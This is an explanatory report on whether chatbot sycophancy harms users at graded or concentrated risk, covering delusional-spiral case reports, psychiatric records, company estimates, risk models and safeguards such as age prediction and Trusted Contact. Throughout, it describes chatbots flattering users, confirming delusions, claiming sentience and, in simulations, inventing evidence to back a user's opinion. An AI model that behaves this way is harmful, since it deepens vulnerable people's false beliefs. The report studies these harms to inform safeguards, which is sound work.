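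To test whether susceptibility varies with psychosis risk, researchers could add the risk questionnaire to an experiment like the one with real quarrels. If 28% of 800 participants scored above the cut-off, the experiment would have about an 80% chance of detecting a 0.7-point difference between the two groups' average responses to sycophancy. Researchers could also use the full risk scores to check whether the effect of sycophancy grew steadily with risk or changed abruptly at some point.

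## What severe cases show, and how graded risk can produce them

Experiments on severe harm would be unethical, so researchers rely on people who report it, patients' records, and chatbot companies' analyses of users' conversations. The press often calls the worst cases "AI psychosis", which is not a diagnosis. People use the term both for a first psychotic episode during heavy chatbot use and for the worsening of an existing illness.

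### People who reported harm

The Human Line Project, a support group for people harmed by chatbots, collects accounts through a form on its website. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 of them, 95 from the people affected and 90 from relatives, partners or friends. Clinicians judged that 102 of the accounts described delusions, which were more often grandiose (58) than persecutory (35). In 50 of those 102, the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs. More than half of the 185 accounts mentioned social isolation, and four described a suicide.

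Across all the accounts, 32.4% of the people had an earlier psychiatric diagnosis and 5.9% had a psychotic disorder. These figures are probably too low, because the form for relatives and friends had no question about diagnoses. Among people reporting on themselves, 52 of 95 (54.7%) had a psychiatric diagnosis and eight (8.4%) had a psychotic disorder. In England, an estimated 0.4% of adults had a psychotic disorder in the past year. That estimate uses a different definition, but people with psychotic disorders seem heavily overrepresented among those reporting harm. But more than 90% of the people who reported on themselves had no diagnosis of a psychotic disorder.

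Neither percentage measures risk, because people whom chatbots had not harmed had no reason to fill in the form. The responses could also underrepresent people with a history of psychosis, because families may be quicker to blame a chatbot for a first breakdown than for the latest of several.

The clinicians suspected a new mental illness in 44.9% of accounts, though nobody could check the diagnoses. They often disagreed about which accounts showed one (kappa = 0.35, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

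Most of the dated cases began between April and September 2025. Morrin and colleagues note that in April OpenAI released its unusually sycophantic GPT-4o update and gave ChatGPT a memory of past chats. But the form only began collecting accounts in August 2025, so most cases would have been recent anyway.

The same support group supplied some of the chat logs for *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages in these logs showed signs of sycophancy, and 15.5% of the users' messages showed delusional thinking. Conversations tended to go on much longer after either side expressed romantic interest or the chatbot described itself as sentient.

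The logs show what a delusional spiral looks like but not who is at risk of one. The researchers found their 19 participants through the support group, a survey and journalists, and excluded logs with no sign of delusions. They did not collect psychiatric histories systematically, and the support group passed on no demographic details. They also had no comparison group of equally heavy users who stayed well. If such users had received just as much flattery, sycophancy alone could not explain why these 19 became delusional.

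### Psychiatric records

In Denmark, researchers searched the notes of 53,974 psychiatric patients for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and common misspellings. The search matched 126 patients, including 38 whose notes were compatible with harm from a chatbot. Eleven of the 38 had delusions. Another 32 patients seemed to use chatbots constructively, such as for company or to learn about their illness.

Everyone in the study was a psychiatric patient, so it provides no evidence about people without a mental illness. It also can't show how the 38 would have fared without a chatbot. Staff didn't routinely ask about chatbots, so the search probably missed many cases of both harm and benefit. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a psychiatrist who worked on the study, argues in Aarhus University's *New research* that enough is known to call chatbots risky for people with severe illnesses such as schizophrenia or bipolar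 disorder.

An American study covered four times as many patients. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) examined records from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. They linked psychosis to chatbot use in 28 of 215,712 mental health patients, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). The study's preprint, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, describes two comparison groups of patients with psychosis: 17 who had used chatbots without apparent harm, and 28 who had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use.

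Of the 28 patients with AI-linked psychosis, 61% were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 29% of patients who had delusions about AI but no known chatbot use. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, told Psychiatric News that people in the early stages of psychosis are "hungry for answers" about what is happening to them. The difference could also arise because clinicians question new patients more thoroughly, or because patients in a first episode tend to be younger and may use chatbots more.

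Even when an episode is a patient's first, the chatbot may not have started it. Bergson and colleagues judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 64% of the 28 cases and was only the subject of the delusions in another 21%. That leaves at most four patients whose symptoms the chatbot might have set off.

### Estimates from chatbot companies

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, a state of extreme energy and elevated or irritable mood. It also estimates that 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot, with some overlap between the two groups. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) calculates that 0.07% of 800 million weekly users is about 560,000 people.

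The estimates describe what users wrote, not their medical histories or the chatbot's effect on them. If ChatGPT's users had psychotic disorders at the same rate as people in England, 0.4%, about 3.2 million of them would have had one in the past year even if chatbots were harmless. The 560,000 could therefore be mostly people who were already ill.

OpenAI also warns that small differences in method can greatly change estimates of something so rare. Suppose 0.03% of users show signs of psychosis or mania, and a detector catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 0.05% of everyone else. It would flag about 0.07% of users, and about two-thirds of those flags would be false alarms.

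Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied conversations instead of users. The researchers, some of them at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, had Claude rate 1.5 million of its own conversations from one week in December 2025. In 0.076% of them, Claude did something that could severely distort the user's view of reality, such as confirming a delusion. In 0.048%, there were signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief. The most common cause was sycophantic validation, and in most of the patterns, the distortion intensified as the conversation went on.

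| Source | What was counted | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Users with possible signs of psychosis or mania | Users active in a week | 0.07% |
| OpenAI | Users with possible heightened attachment | Users active in a week | 0.15% |
| Sharma and colleagues | Conversations with signs of an adopted distorted belief | 1.5 million conversations | 0.048% |
| Danish records | Patients with possible harm of any kind | 53,974 psychiatric patients | 0.070% |
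| Bergson and colleagues | Patients with psychosis linked to chatbot use | 215,712 mental health patients | 0.013% |

These figures should not be ranked, because each has a different denominator. A rate per conversation is especially hard to convert into a rate per person. Suppose everyone has 500 conversations a year. If the 0.048% were spread evenly, about 21% of users would have at least one such conversation within a year. If they all came from a few people whose every conversation was of this kind, only 0.048% of users would be affected. The dimensional and taxon hypotheses differ on how concentrated these conversations are among users, so a company that could link conversations to anonymous accounts would learn far more.

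Sharma and colleagues provide some evidence of a gradient. They used Claude to rate how vulnerable each user seemed, on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". "Severe" meant an acute crisis and applied to about one conversation in 300. Both the potential for harm and the signs that harm had occurred generally rose with each level. But vulnerability here meant a state visible in the conversation, not an earlier diagnosis. Claude also made all the ratings from the same text, so a user who expressed strange beliefs could have scored high on both vulnerability and distortion. Four levels are also too few to show whether there is a boundary within the "severe" group.

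### Can a chatbot cause psychosis in someone with no predisposition?

The best evidence that severe cases can occur in people with no known history of mental illness comes from individual case reports. *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Østergaard, 2026) describes a man in his twenties with no personal or family history of mental illness. He began using ChatGPT intensively for his master's thesis, then turned to it for advice on personal matters. Over eight weeks, he became manic and convinced that he had found a way to predict the stock market and protect Europe from American tariffs. ChatGPT consistently supported these beliefs. Doctors found no drug use or physical illness. Seven months after leaving hospital, he had no symptoms and was working full-time.

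Most of the other apparent cases of new onset involve additional causes. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis or mania who came to believe she could contact her dead brother through a chatbot. *Lost in Delusion* (2026), which tabulates published cases, notes that she had a history of depression, anxiety and ADHD, had gone 36 hours without sleep and had resumed taking stimulants. The table also includes a 30-year-old autistic man with no earlier psychiatric problems, who was severely short of sleep and exchanged more than 1,400 messages with a chatbot in 48 hours.

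Those who think chatbots play a causal role can cite the order of events and the chatbot's part in developing the false beliefs. But people have long incorporated new technology into delusions. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* mentions a 1919 work on patients who believed an "influencing machine" was controlling them through invisible wires. Unlike that machine, a chatbot can reply with new reasons to believe. This makes it more plausible that chatbots strengthen delusions, but it doesn't establish that they start them.

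Sceptics argue that a first episode often reveals a predisposition that no one had noticed. In the University of Michigan's *AI and psychosis*, the psychiatrist Stephan Taylor says that psychosis can follow a triggering event, such as drug use or a breakup, in someone with an underlying vulnerability. Having no family history of psychosis doesn't rule out such a vulnerability, since most people with schizophrenia have no parent or sibling with the illness. In Harvard's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026), the psychiatrist John Torous says that what doctors are seeing in emergency departments and clinics "seems very different" from press accounts.

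Coincidence must also account for some cases. The usual estimate is close to 25 first psychotic episodes per 100,000 people each year. At that rate, about 200,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users would have one each year, or some 31,000 in any eight weeks, even if the chatbot had no effect. Some of them would be using it intensively at the time. Mania may also cause heavy use rather than result from it, because people who are becoming manic sleep less and talk more, and a chatbot is available all night.

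If sceptics assume that everyone who becomes psychotic was predisposed, no case could count against their claim. To test it, researchers would have to measure predisposition before the episode, for example with questionnaires, family history and genetic scores. If predisposition is a continuum, as the evidence on paranoia suggests, everyone may have some. It would then be more useful to ask how far down the continuum serious harm extends, and how much flattery, lost sleep and chatting it takes.

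There is better evidence that chatbots worsen existing symptoms than that they cause entirely new illness, but neither is proven. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, concludes that the reports can suggest mechanisms but can't establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. In the case described in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, doctors considered the chatbot one of several interacting factors and not the primary cause.

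### A threshold on a continuous trait

Severe cases can look like a separate group even if risk is a continuum and everyone reacts to the chatbot in the same way. Suppose risk follows a bell curve, and people become delusional only if they are more than 3 standard deviations (SD) above the average. About 0.13% of people would be over that threshold. If chatbots moved everyone up by 0.5 SD, anyone who started between 2.5 and 3 SD would cross the threshold, and the share over it would rise to 0.62%.

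In a population of 100,000, the number of people with delusions would rise from 135 to 621. Everyone would move toward the threshold by the same amount, but the 486 new patients would be those who started closest to it, all in the top 1% of risk. A psychiatrist might therefore wrongly conclude that chatbots affect only a vulnerable few.

The rarer the harm, the larger the proportional increase from the same shift.

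| Threshold for harm | Share harmed at first | Share harmed after a shift of 0.5 SD | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 SD | 2.28% | 6.68% | 2.9 times |
| 3 SD | 0.13% | 0.62% | 4.6 times |
| 4 SD | 0.003% | 0.023% | 7.3 times |

A small average effect could therefore greatly change the rate of rare outcomes. A shift of 0.2 SD would nearly double the share of people above 3 SD. Ibrahim and colleagues found some effects about that large, but on outcomes such as how much effort it takes to be understood. Nobody knows whether chatbots shift the risk of psychosis.

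A threshold could also explain why some patients have no obvious history. A person's risk probably depends on temporary conditions, such as sleep loss or drug use, as well as on lasting predisposition. If each accounts for half of the variation in risk, people over the threshold after the 0.5 SD shift would average 2 SD above the population mean in predisposition, but about 9% of them would be less than 1 SD above it. These people would have seemed unremarkable beforehand and crossed the threshold because their temporary conditions were unusually bad. The sleepless nights and stimulant use in the published cases fit this pattern.

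### Feedback over many exchanges

Two groups can also form gradually, as small differences between people compound. Suppose someone mentions an odd idea to a chatbot, the chatbot supports it, and the person returns to it with slightly more or less conviction. In the simplest model,

strength after n exchanges = starting strength × rⁿ

where r = 1 + reinforcement − doubt. If the chatbot's support adds 10% to the belief at each exchange and the person's own doubts remove 15%, r is 0.95. After 50 exchanges, the belief has fallen to 8% of its starting strength. If the person's doubts remove only 5%, r is 1.05 and the belief grows more than elevenfold.

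The table shows five people who start with the same belief, at a strength of 10 on a scale from 0 to 100. They differ only in how much they doubt it. The belief stops growing once it reaches 100.

| r | After 10 exchanges | After 50 | After 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.98 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1.02 | 12 | 27 | 100 |
| 1.05 | 16 | 100 | 100 |

After ten exchanges, the five are still close together. After 200, two are completely convinced, two have forgotten the idea, and only the person whose doubts exactly balance the chatbot's support is in between. A taxometric analysis of their final beliefs might well find a taxon, even though doubt is a continuous trait. An experiment with only a few rounds of chat, like the one on real quarrels, would show only the small, graded differences of the early exchanges.

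The model does have a boundary at r = 1, but which users are above it depends on the chatbot as well as the person. If r followed a bell curve across users, with an average of 0.95 and an SD of 0.04, about 11% of users would have beliefs that grow. If the chatbot's reinforcement then fell from 10% to 5%, everyone's r would drop by 0.05 and the share would shrink to 0.6%. Most of the supposedly vulnerable group would no longer be vulnerable, even though the users themselves had not changed.

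The escalating conversations that Sharma and colleagues found provide some support for feedback. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* similarly describes a minority of users who drift towards delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks, and notes that risk "rarely appears at a single tipping point". But conversations would also escalate if a person were becoming ill for unrelated reasons and telling the chatbot about it.

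### Identical users with opposite outcomes

Chandra and colleagues showed that chance alone can separate users into two groups, even if every user is the same. In their simulations, the user is trying to work out whether something is true, such as whether vaccines are safe. The user starts out evenly divided and has 100 rounds of conversation with a chatbot. Each round has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion. The more strongly they lean towards one side, the more likely they are to state it.
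2. The chatbot looks at two new pieces of evidence, each of which has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth.
3. An impartial chatbot reports one of the two at random. A sycophantic one reports whatever best supports the opinion the user just stated, and invents evidence if necessary.
4. The user revises their belief by Bayes' rule, the mathematically correct way to update on evidence, assuming that the chatbot is impartial.

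Each reported piece of evidence multiplies or divides the user's odds on the falsehood by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. The user becomes 99% certain of the falsehood after hearing 12 more reports for it than against it, since 1.5¹² is about 130. Chandra and colleagues call this a catastrophic delusional spiral.

With an impartial chatbot, such spirals almost never happened. They became more common as the chatbot flattered more often, and even flattery in 10% of rounds increased them by a statistically significant amount. When the chatbot flattered in every round, half of the users became certain of the falsehood. An early lean toward one opinion made the user more likely to voice it, the chatbot then supported it, and the lean grew, even though the simulated chatbot had no goal of persuading anyone.

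When the chatbot flattered 80% of the time, some users quickly became confident of the truth and others of the falsehood. They all started with the same belief and reasoned the same way, so only luck made the difference. A researcher who saw only their final beliefs would find two separate groups and might look for a distinguishing trait that didn't exist.

Restricting the chatbot to true statements made spirals less common but didn't prevent them. Each of the two pieces of evidence has a 40% chance of supporting the false opinion, so an impartial chatbot would report evidence for it 40% of the time. If the user voices that opinion, a sycophantic chatbot would report evidence for it 64% of the time (1 − 0.6 × 0.6), because it chooses a supporting piece whenever there is one. Users who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic did better. They coped better with constant flattery than with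 moderate flattery, which was harder to detect, and selected true evidence misled them more than invented evidence did.

The simulations show that flawless reasoning doesn't prevent spirals, but they don't measure how often spirals happen in real life. They also model something much milder than psychosis. The simulated user starts with a 50% belief in the falsehood, while most people would give almost no credence to the idea that they are a prophet. A user who started at one chance in 1,000 would need 29 more supporting reports than opposing ones, instead of 12, to become equally convinced. That user would also voice the idea only about once in 1,000 rounds, so a sycophantic chatbot would nearly always be supporting the truth.

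Psychosis proneness, a graded trait, could increase risk because people who already give some credence to strange ideas would raise them more often and need less confirmation to be convinced. Spirals would then be concentrated among people high in the trait even if everyone reasoned the same way.

Real people can resist better than the ideal reasoner that Chandra and colleagues present as an upper limit. Someone who ignores the chatbot, asks a friend or gets bored after five minutes won't spiral, but the simulated users do none of these things. The model also leaves out lost sleep and social withdrawal, which feature in many of the reported cases.

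### When people at higher risk use chatbots more

Differences in use can make a graded risk look more concentrated than it is. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* reports that people at elevated risk of psychosis are more likely to use digital media in problematic ways, and Buck and Maheux found heavier chatbot use among young adults with high risk scores. Age may contribute too. The University of Michigan cites survey data in which 22% of Americans aged 18 to 21, the peak years for the onset of psychosis, used AI for mental health advice.

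Suppose 5% of people are at high risk and use chatbots three times as much as everyone else, but each hour of use harms everyone equally. The high-risk group would suffer about 14% of the harm. If each hour were also twice as harmful to them, they would suffer 24%. Their share of a clinic's cases would then be nearly five times their share of the population, although they were only twice as susceptible.

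Feedback would widen the gap further. In the model above, someone with an r of 1.02 is barely more convinced after 10 exchanges but certain after 200. Two equally susceptible people could therefore appear to belong to different groups, one vulnerable and one resistant, simply because one was lonelier or had more free time at night.

### What would distinguish these explanations from a taxon

If a chatbot became more sycophantic, the share of people harmed would change differently under the two models. Under the threshold model, raising everyone's risk by 0.5, 1 and 1.5 SD would increase the share harmed to 0.62%, 2.28% and 6.68%, as people with lower initial risk crossed the threshold. If instead a distinct group (a taxon) of 0.5% were vulnerable and everyone else were nearly immune, the share would level off at about 0.5%. It would be wrong to increase sycophancy to test this, but companies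 change their models every few months. They could use the same detector to compare the rate of psychosis-related conversations before and after each change, and check whether a less sycophantic model mainly spares people with lower risk scores.

Near misses also help distinguish graded risk from a vulnerable subgroup. In the threshold example, for every person harmed after the 0.5 SD shift, between two and three others would be less than half an SD short of the threshold. Some of them would probably have suspicious or grandiose ideas that they still doubted. There would be few such people if the vulnerable formed a taxon and the majority were nearly immune.

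Near misses also become scarce under the feedback model, but only late in the process. To distinguish feedback from a taxon, researchers would need to follow users from their first conversations. If feedback is responsible, early reactions should be graded and the differences between users should grow over time, whereas members of a taxon should react differently from other users from the start. A taxon whose predisposition emerges only after weeks of use would be harder to distinguish from feedback, but its members should share some marker that researchers could measure before they first used the AI.

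If luck determines who spirals, as in the simulations by Chandra and colleagues, people who have spiralled once should be no more likely than anyone else to spiral on a new subject. Repeated spirals in the same people, across different topics and chatbots, would point to a lasting trait but would not show whether it is graded. To test that, researchers would have to measure the trait in many people beforehand and check whether the rate of harm jumps at some score.

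UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* describes a plan by researchers at UCSF and Stanford to compare patients' chat logs with their psychiatric histories and treatment records. This could show whether heavy use began before or after the first symptoms. To learn who is vulnerable, the researchers would also need logs from people who chatted as much and received as much flattery but stayed well.

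## Choosing between safeguards for some users and for all

A chatbot company can make its model less sycophantic for everyone, or it can look for the users most at risk and treat them differently. Doctors have long faced the same choice, and the British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose set out its logic in 1985.

### High-risk and population strategies

A high-risk strategy is to find the people most likely to fall ill and protect them individually, for example by screening for high blood pressure and prescribing tablets. A population strategy is to address a cause of the disease in everyone, for example by reducing the salt in food. The high-risk strategy gives each patient a good reason to cooperate. But it leaves the cause in place, so the screening can never stop, and screening is often poor at predicting who will fall ill.

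A high-risk strategy can also miss most of the cases. In Rose's example of Down's syndrome, mothers under 30 had the lowest risk but had 51% of the babies with the syndrome, because they had 78% of all babies. Mothers aged 40 or over, whose risk was far higher, had only about 1% of all babies and 13% of those with the syndrome.

Rose used the term "prevention paradox" for a measure that greatly benefits a population but does little for any one person in it. Most people who wear a seat belt, for instance, never need it. Later researchers also use the term when most of the harm falls outside the high-risk group.

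Rose also warned against studying only why some individuals fall ill. If everyone smoked 20 cigarettes a day, comparing people with and without lung cancer would suggest that the disease was genetic, because only susceptibility would differ. Similarly, if nearly every popular chatbot flatters its users, comparing harmed and unharmed users will reveal personal vulnerabilities but not the effect of the flattery. So even if most patients with AI-linked delusions turn out to have been vulnerable beforehand, reducing sycophancy for everyone might have prevented many cases.

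### Two cases per million users

Suppose a million people use a chatbot, and 1% of them have a 5% risk of serious harm over a year. In this high-risk group, 500 people would be harmed. Whether they are most of the people harmed depends on the risk to the other 990,000 users.

| Risk for everyone else | Harmed in the high-risk group | Harmed outside it | Share of harm outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
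| 0.2% | 500 | 1,980 | 80% |
| 0.01% | 500 | 99 | 17% |

If a share q of users is at high risk, and their risk is R times everyone else's, then

share of harm in the high-risk group = qR / (qR + 1 − q)

In the first row, four-fifths of the harm falls on people outside the group, even though an R of 25 sounds like a strong case for targeting. In the second row, R is 500. A group of 1% accounts for half of the harm only when R reaches 99.

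The universal safeguard is better in the first case, and the targeted one is better in the second. Suppose a universal safeguard lowers everyone's risk by 20%, while a targeted one halves the risk for the 90% of high-risk users it reaches. The targeted safeguard would prevent harm to 225 people in either case, while the universal one would prevent harm to 496 in the first case and 120 in the second.

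Knowing whether high-risk users form a taxon would not be enough to decide between safeguards for some users and for all. Both rows could describe a taxon of 1% of users, and in the first row, protecting only those users would not prevent most of the harm. Harm can also be concentrated without a taxon. In the threshold model, where people become delusional once their total risk passes a fixed level, the 1% of people at highest risk accounted for all the new cases even though risk was continuous.

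But a company could never measure everything that contributes to someone's risk. If it knew only each person's lasting predisposition, and this accounted for half of the variation in risk, the 1% of people with the highest predisposition would suffer only about a third of the harm in the threshold model after the 0.5 SD shift. How well targeting works therefore depends on how well the available marker predicts risk, as well as on how concentrated the risk is.

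The most useful evidence would be a risk curve, which shows the chance of harm at each level of a score that a company could obtain. A distinct vulnerable group (a taxon) might produce a step in the curve, but the choice of safeguard depends on the level of risk and the number of people on each side of that step. Nobody has measured such a curve for sycophancy. It probably differs by outcome, since the effects on people's judgements of their quarrels were too large to come from 1% of users, while psychosis may be concentrated in a much smaller group.

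### The dispute over gambling

Gambling researchers have risk scores and harm questionnaires from thousands of people but still disagree about whether most of the harm falls outside the high-risk group.

Browne, Rawat and colleagues (2021) argue in *The Evolution of Gambling-Related Harm Measurement* that most gambling harm falls on people who are not problem gamblers. Two members of the team studied 72 possible harms and found that low- and moderate-risk gamblers accounted for most of them, including serious ones such as losing a job. An analysis of wellbeing scores attributed 46.2% of the total harm to low-risk gamblers, 38.5% to moderate-risk gamblers and 15.3% to problem gamblers. *National burden of gambling in Japan* likewise found that people at no or low risk accounted for a large share of every category of harm.

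Delfabbro, King and Georgiou (2022) object that many of the harms low-risk gamblers report most often are only time or money diverted from other uses. Spending $20 on lottery tickets leaves less to save, but so does spending it at the cinema. The paradox will always appear if the threshold for counting someone as harmed is low enough. In an online sample of 554 gamblers, Delfabbro and other researchers found that each group's share of the harm depended greatly on that threshold.

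In reply, Browne and colleagues cite evidence that people who reported the disputed items, such as reduced savings, also had lower wellbeing and more distress. That doesn't prove that gambling caused the distress. But they make a good case for measuring lost wellbeing by degree instead of sorting people into "harmed" and "not harmed".

The answer also depends on how severe the harm is. Raybould, Larkin and Tunney (2021), in *Is there a health inequality in gambling related harms?*, found that most harms occurred in the lower-risk groups but that the most severe ones were most common among problem gamblers. In a New South Wales study that covered only moderate to severe harms, problem gamblers accounted for about half of them. A chatbot company should expect the same pattern. If feeling a little too sure of oneself counts as harm, ordinary users will probably suffer nearly all of it, but their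 share of hospital admissions could be far smaller, so the company would have to estimate the two shares separately.

Research on alcohol suggests that sorting people by average behaviour can also mislead. *Unravelling the preventive paradox for acute alcohol problems* found that the preventive paradox disappeared when researchers considered how much people had drunk on their heaviest recent day, or on the day they came to harm. Many people with a low average intake had drunk heavily on that day. Similarly, a person who rarely uses a chatbot but talks to one through two sleepless nights would look like a low-risk user on average. A safeguard that responds to dangerous sessions could protect that person even if one aimed at high-risk users missed them.

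Universal measures can also reach the people at highest risk. *Gambling consumption and harm* reports that young people gambled less often after Norway banned gambling machines from accepting banknotes in 2006, and that the decline occurred at low, intermediate and high levels of gambling. According to the review, population-wide measures are particularly promising where risk rises in a straight line with consumption, or rises early and then levels off.

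### How many flags would be false

A targeted safeguard needs a way to recognise the users it should protect. Sensitivity and specificity measure how well a detector does this. Sensitivity is the share of the users needing protection that it flags, and specificity is the share of other users that it does not flag.

Suppose 0.1% of a million users are in danger, and a detector has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity. It flags 900 of the 1,000 people in danger and misses 100. It also flags 1% of the other 999,000, which is 9,990 people. Only about 8% of its flags are correct, because so few users are in danger.

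| Share of users in the group | Specificity | Correct flags | False flags | Missed | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 900 | 9,990 | 100 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 900 | 999 | 100 | 47% |
| 1% | 99% | 9,000 | 9,900 | 1,000 | 48% |
| 10% | 99% | 90,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 | 91% |

Improving specificity from 99% to 99.9% removes nine in ten false flags. Companies can usually do this by requiring stronger evidence before flagging anyone, but the detector will then miss more true cases. At the same error rates, a much larger share of flags will be correct for a common characteristic, such as being under 18, than for a rare one, such as being in the early stages of psychosis.

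False flags accumulate with repeated checks. If the detector ran once a week and its errors were independent, it would flag about 41% of unaffected users at least once in a year. In practice it would probably flag the same people repeatedly, such as novelists who write about delusions. It would then flag fewer users overall, but flag those few far more often.

Whether 11 false flags for each correct one are too many depends on how much the response to a flag harms wrongly flagged users. A slightly more careful reply does them very little harm, but a message to their family could do a great deal.

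### Targeted safeguards in late 2026

OpenAI has described its targeted safeguards in detail. The table draws on OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) and *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), and on its post estimating how many users show signs of psychosis or mania.

| Safeguard | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Age prediction | Topics, times of use and other signals suggest that a user is under 18 | ChatGPT moves the account to the teen version, and an adult can prove their age to leave it |
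| Limits for minors | The user gives an age from 13 to 17, or the system predicts one under 18 | Less sensitive content, a rule against romantic language or claims to have feelings, and possible alerts to a linked parent |
| Distress detection and routing | Signs of distress in a conversation | A safer model may take over, and ChatGPT suggests professional help or a hotline |
| Trusted Contact | Serious signs of self-harm in an adult who has signed up | Staff review the case and may send a short alert to a person the user chose |

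ChatGPT began predicting users' ages on 20 January 2026 (Panzer, 2026, *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users*). OpenAI acknowledges that the system makes mistakes but publishes no error rate on its help page. Testers at the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, tried to trigger it from accounts registered to adults (Fowler, 2026, *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*). In a week, they sent about 1,000 prompts about puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework, and later they repeatedly said they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies but never switched an account to the teen version. The system can therefore miss obvious cases, though a few test accounts can't show how often it misses real teenagers.

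ChatGPT's age detection also misclassifies adults as teenagers. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that adults were stuck in the teen version and that some could leave it only by supplying an official ID or a selfie video.

The limits for minors have worked unevenly even on accounts registered to teenagers. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) compared ChatGPT's answers to the same prompts before and after the teen version launched in August. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual roleplay and more often encouraged teenagers to talk to a trusted adult. But among prompts that clinicians thought called for a crisis resource, the share of replies naming a hotline fell from 33% to 23%, and referrals to a specific professional fell from 68% to 58%. OpenAI may have changed other things about the model in those weeks, so the teen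 version may not have caused these declines.

Testers received no parental alerts from more than a dozen newly linked accounts, even after explicit talk of suicide. They received four from accounts that already had weeks of sensitive conversations. OpenAI later said that alerts can take several hours to activate on a new account, but Fowler says that failures continued well beyond that. If the system does wait for evidence to accumulate, it would raise fewer false alarms but miss a teenager's first disclosure, as the detection arithmetic predicts.

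Age is also only a rough marker of susceptibility. None of these tests compared flattery's effect on teenagers with its effect on adults. If protections end at 18, people lose them just as they reach the peak years for the onset of psychosis.

Most of the published evidence on distress detection comes from OpenAI's automated tests of the model's replies. Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* reports that an update to GPT-5 raised compliance with the company's guidelines from 27% to 92% in conversations about psychosis and mania, from 77% to 91% for suicide and self-harm, and from 50% to 97% for emotional reliance. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, OpenAI says non-compliant responses fell by 65% to 80%, depending on the topic.

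These gains are large, but they measure how well ChatGPT followed its guidelines. Nobody has published evidence that users fared better as a result. OpenAI built its test sets around cases that earlier models had handled badly, so the scores do not represent ordinary conversations. A new model would also be unlikely to fail on exactly the same cases, which could explain part of the improvement.

Safeguards are known to be weaker in long conversations, and in 2025 OpenAI listed strengthening them there among the improvements it still had to make. ChatGPT has since begun using short safety summaries to recognise risks that emerge gradually. This method should suit delusional spirals well, since they also develop over many messages, but OpenAI has so far applied it only to self-harm and harm to others.

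Trusted Contact has the same gap. A user who becomes convinced they have discovered new physics and stops sleeping would not trigger an alert unless they also talked about harming themselves. The feature is also voluntary, and the contact has to accept an invitation within a week. If 10% of users signed up and the system caught 90% of the cases among them, it would reach only 9% of all cases. OpenAI cites research showing that social connection protects against suicide, but not a trial of the feature itself.

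### Privacy, stigma and missed cases

To find vulnerable users, a company has to infer something about their health from what they write. Trusted Contact limits the harm by having trained people check every alert, aiming to do so within an hour, and by leaving the conversation out of the message to the contact. Leaving it out protects the user's privacy from the contact but not from the reviewers. Human review is also hard to do at scale. Youth AI Safety Institute cites a claim that ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users. The detector in the first row of the flag table would flag about 10.9 million of them each time it ran, and checking those flags would take 1.8 million hours at ten minutes each.

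Persona, the outside company that runs OpenAI's age checks, deletes the selfie or ID within seven days, and OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an estimated age. No comparable document could prove that someone is not predisposed to psychosis, so a user wrongly flagged as predisposed would have no simple way to appeal.

A flag may also change how people see themselves and how they use the chatbot. Rose pointed out that screening turns people who felt well into patients. A user who learns that ChatGPT has flagged them as unstable may feel ashamed, or take it as confirmation that someone is watching them. Others may avoid words they think will trigger an alert, which would make the people who most want to hide their distress the hardest to detect.

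If the company relaxes its general standards because it trusts the detector, the people the detector misses would talk to a more flattering model than before, with no protection. In the example, this would happen to 100 of every 1,000 people in danger.

### Universal safeguards

Training a model to be less sycophantic protects people whom no detector would flag. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 when giving relationship advice, after it added training data on such advice. The improvement extended to other kinds of personal guidance. OpenAI says that GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer "non-ideal" responses than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies and was less sycophantic. Both companies changed other things between the models, so the new training may not be the only cause of these improvements.

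The benefit could be greater than these percentages suggest. In the feedback model, a modest reduction in the chatbot's support was enough to make most growing beliefs fade. But if a chatbot still supports the beliefs of people who are already nearly certain, halving its average sycophancy may do little for them. A company would need to check how the reduction is distributed across conversations.

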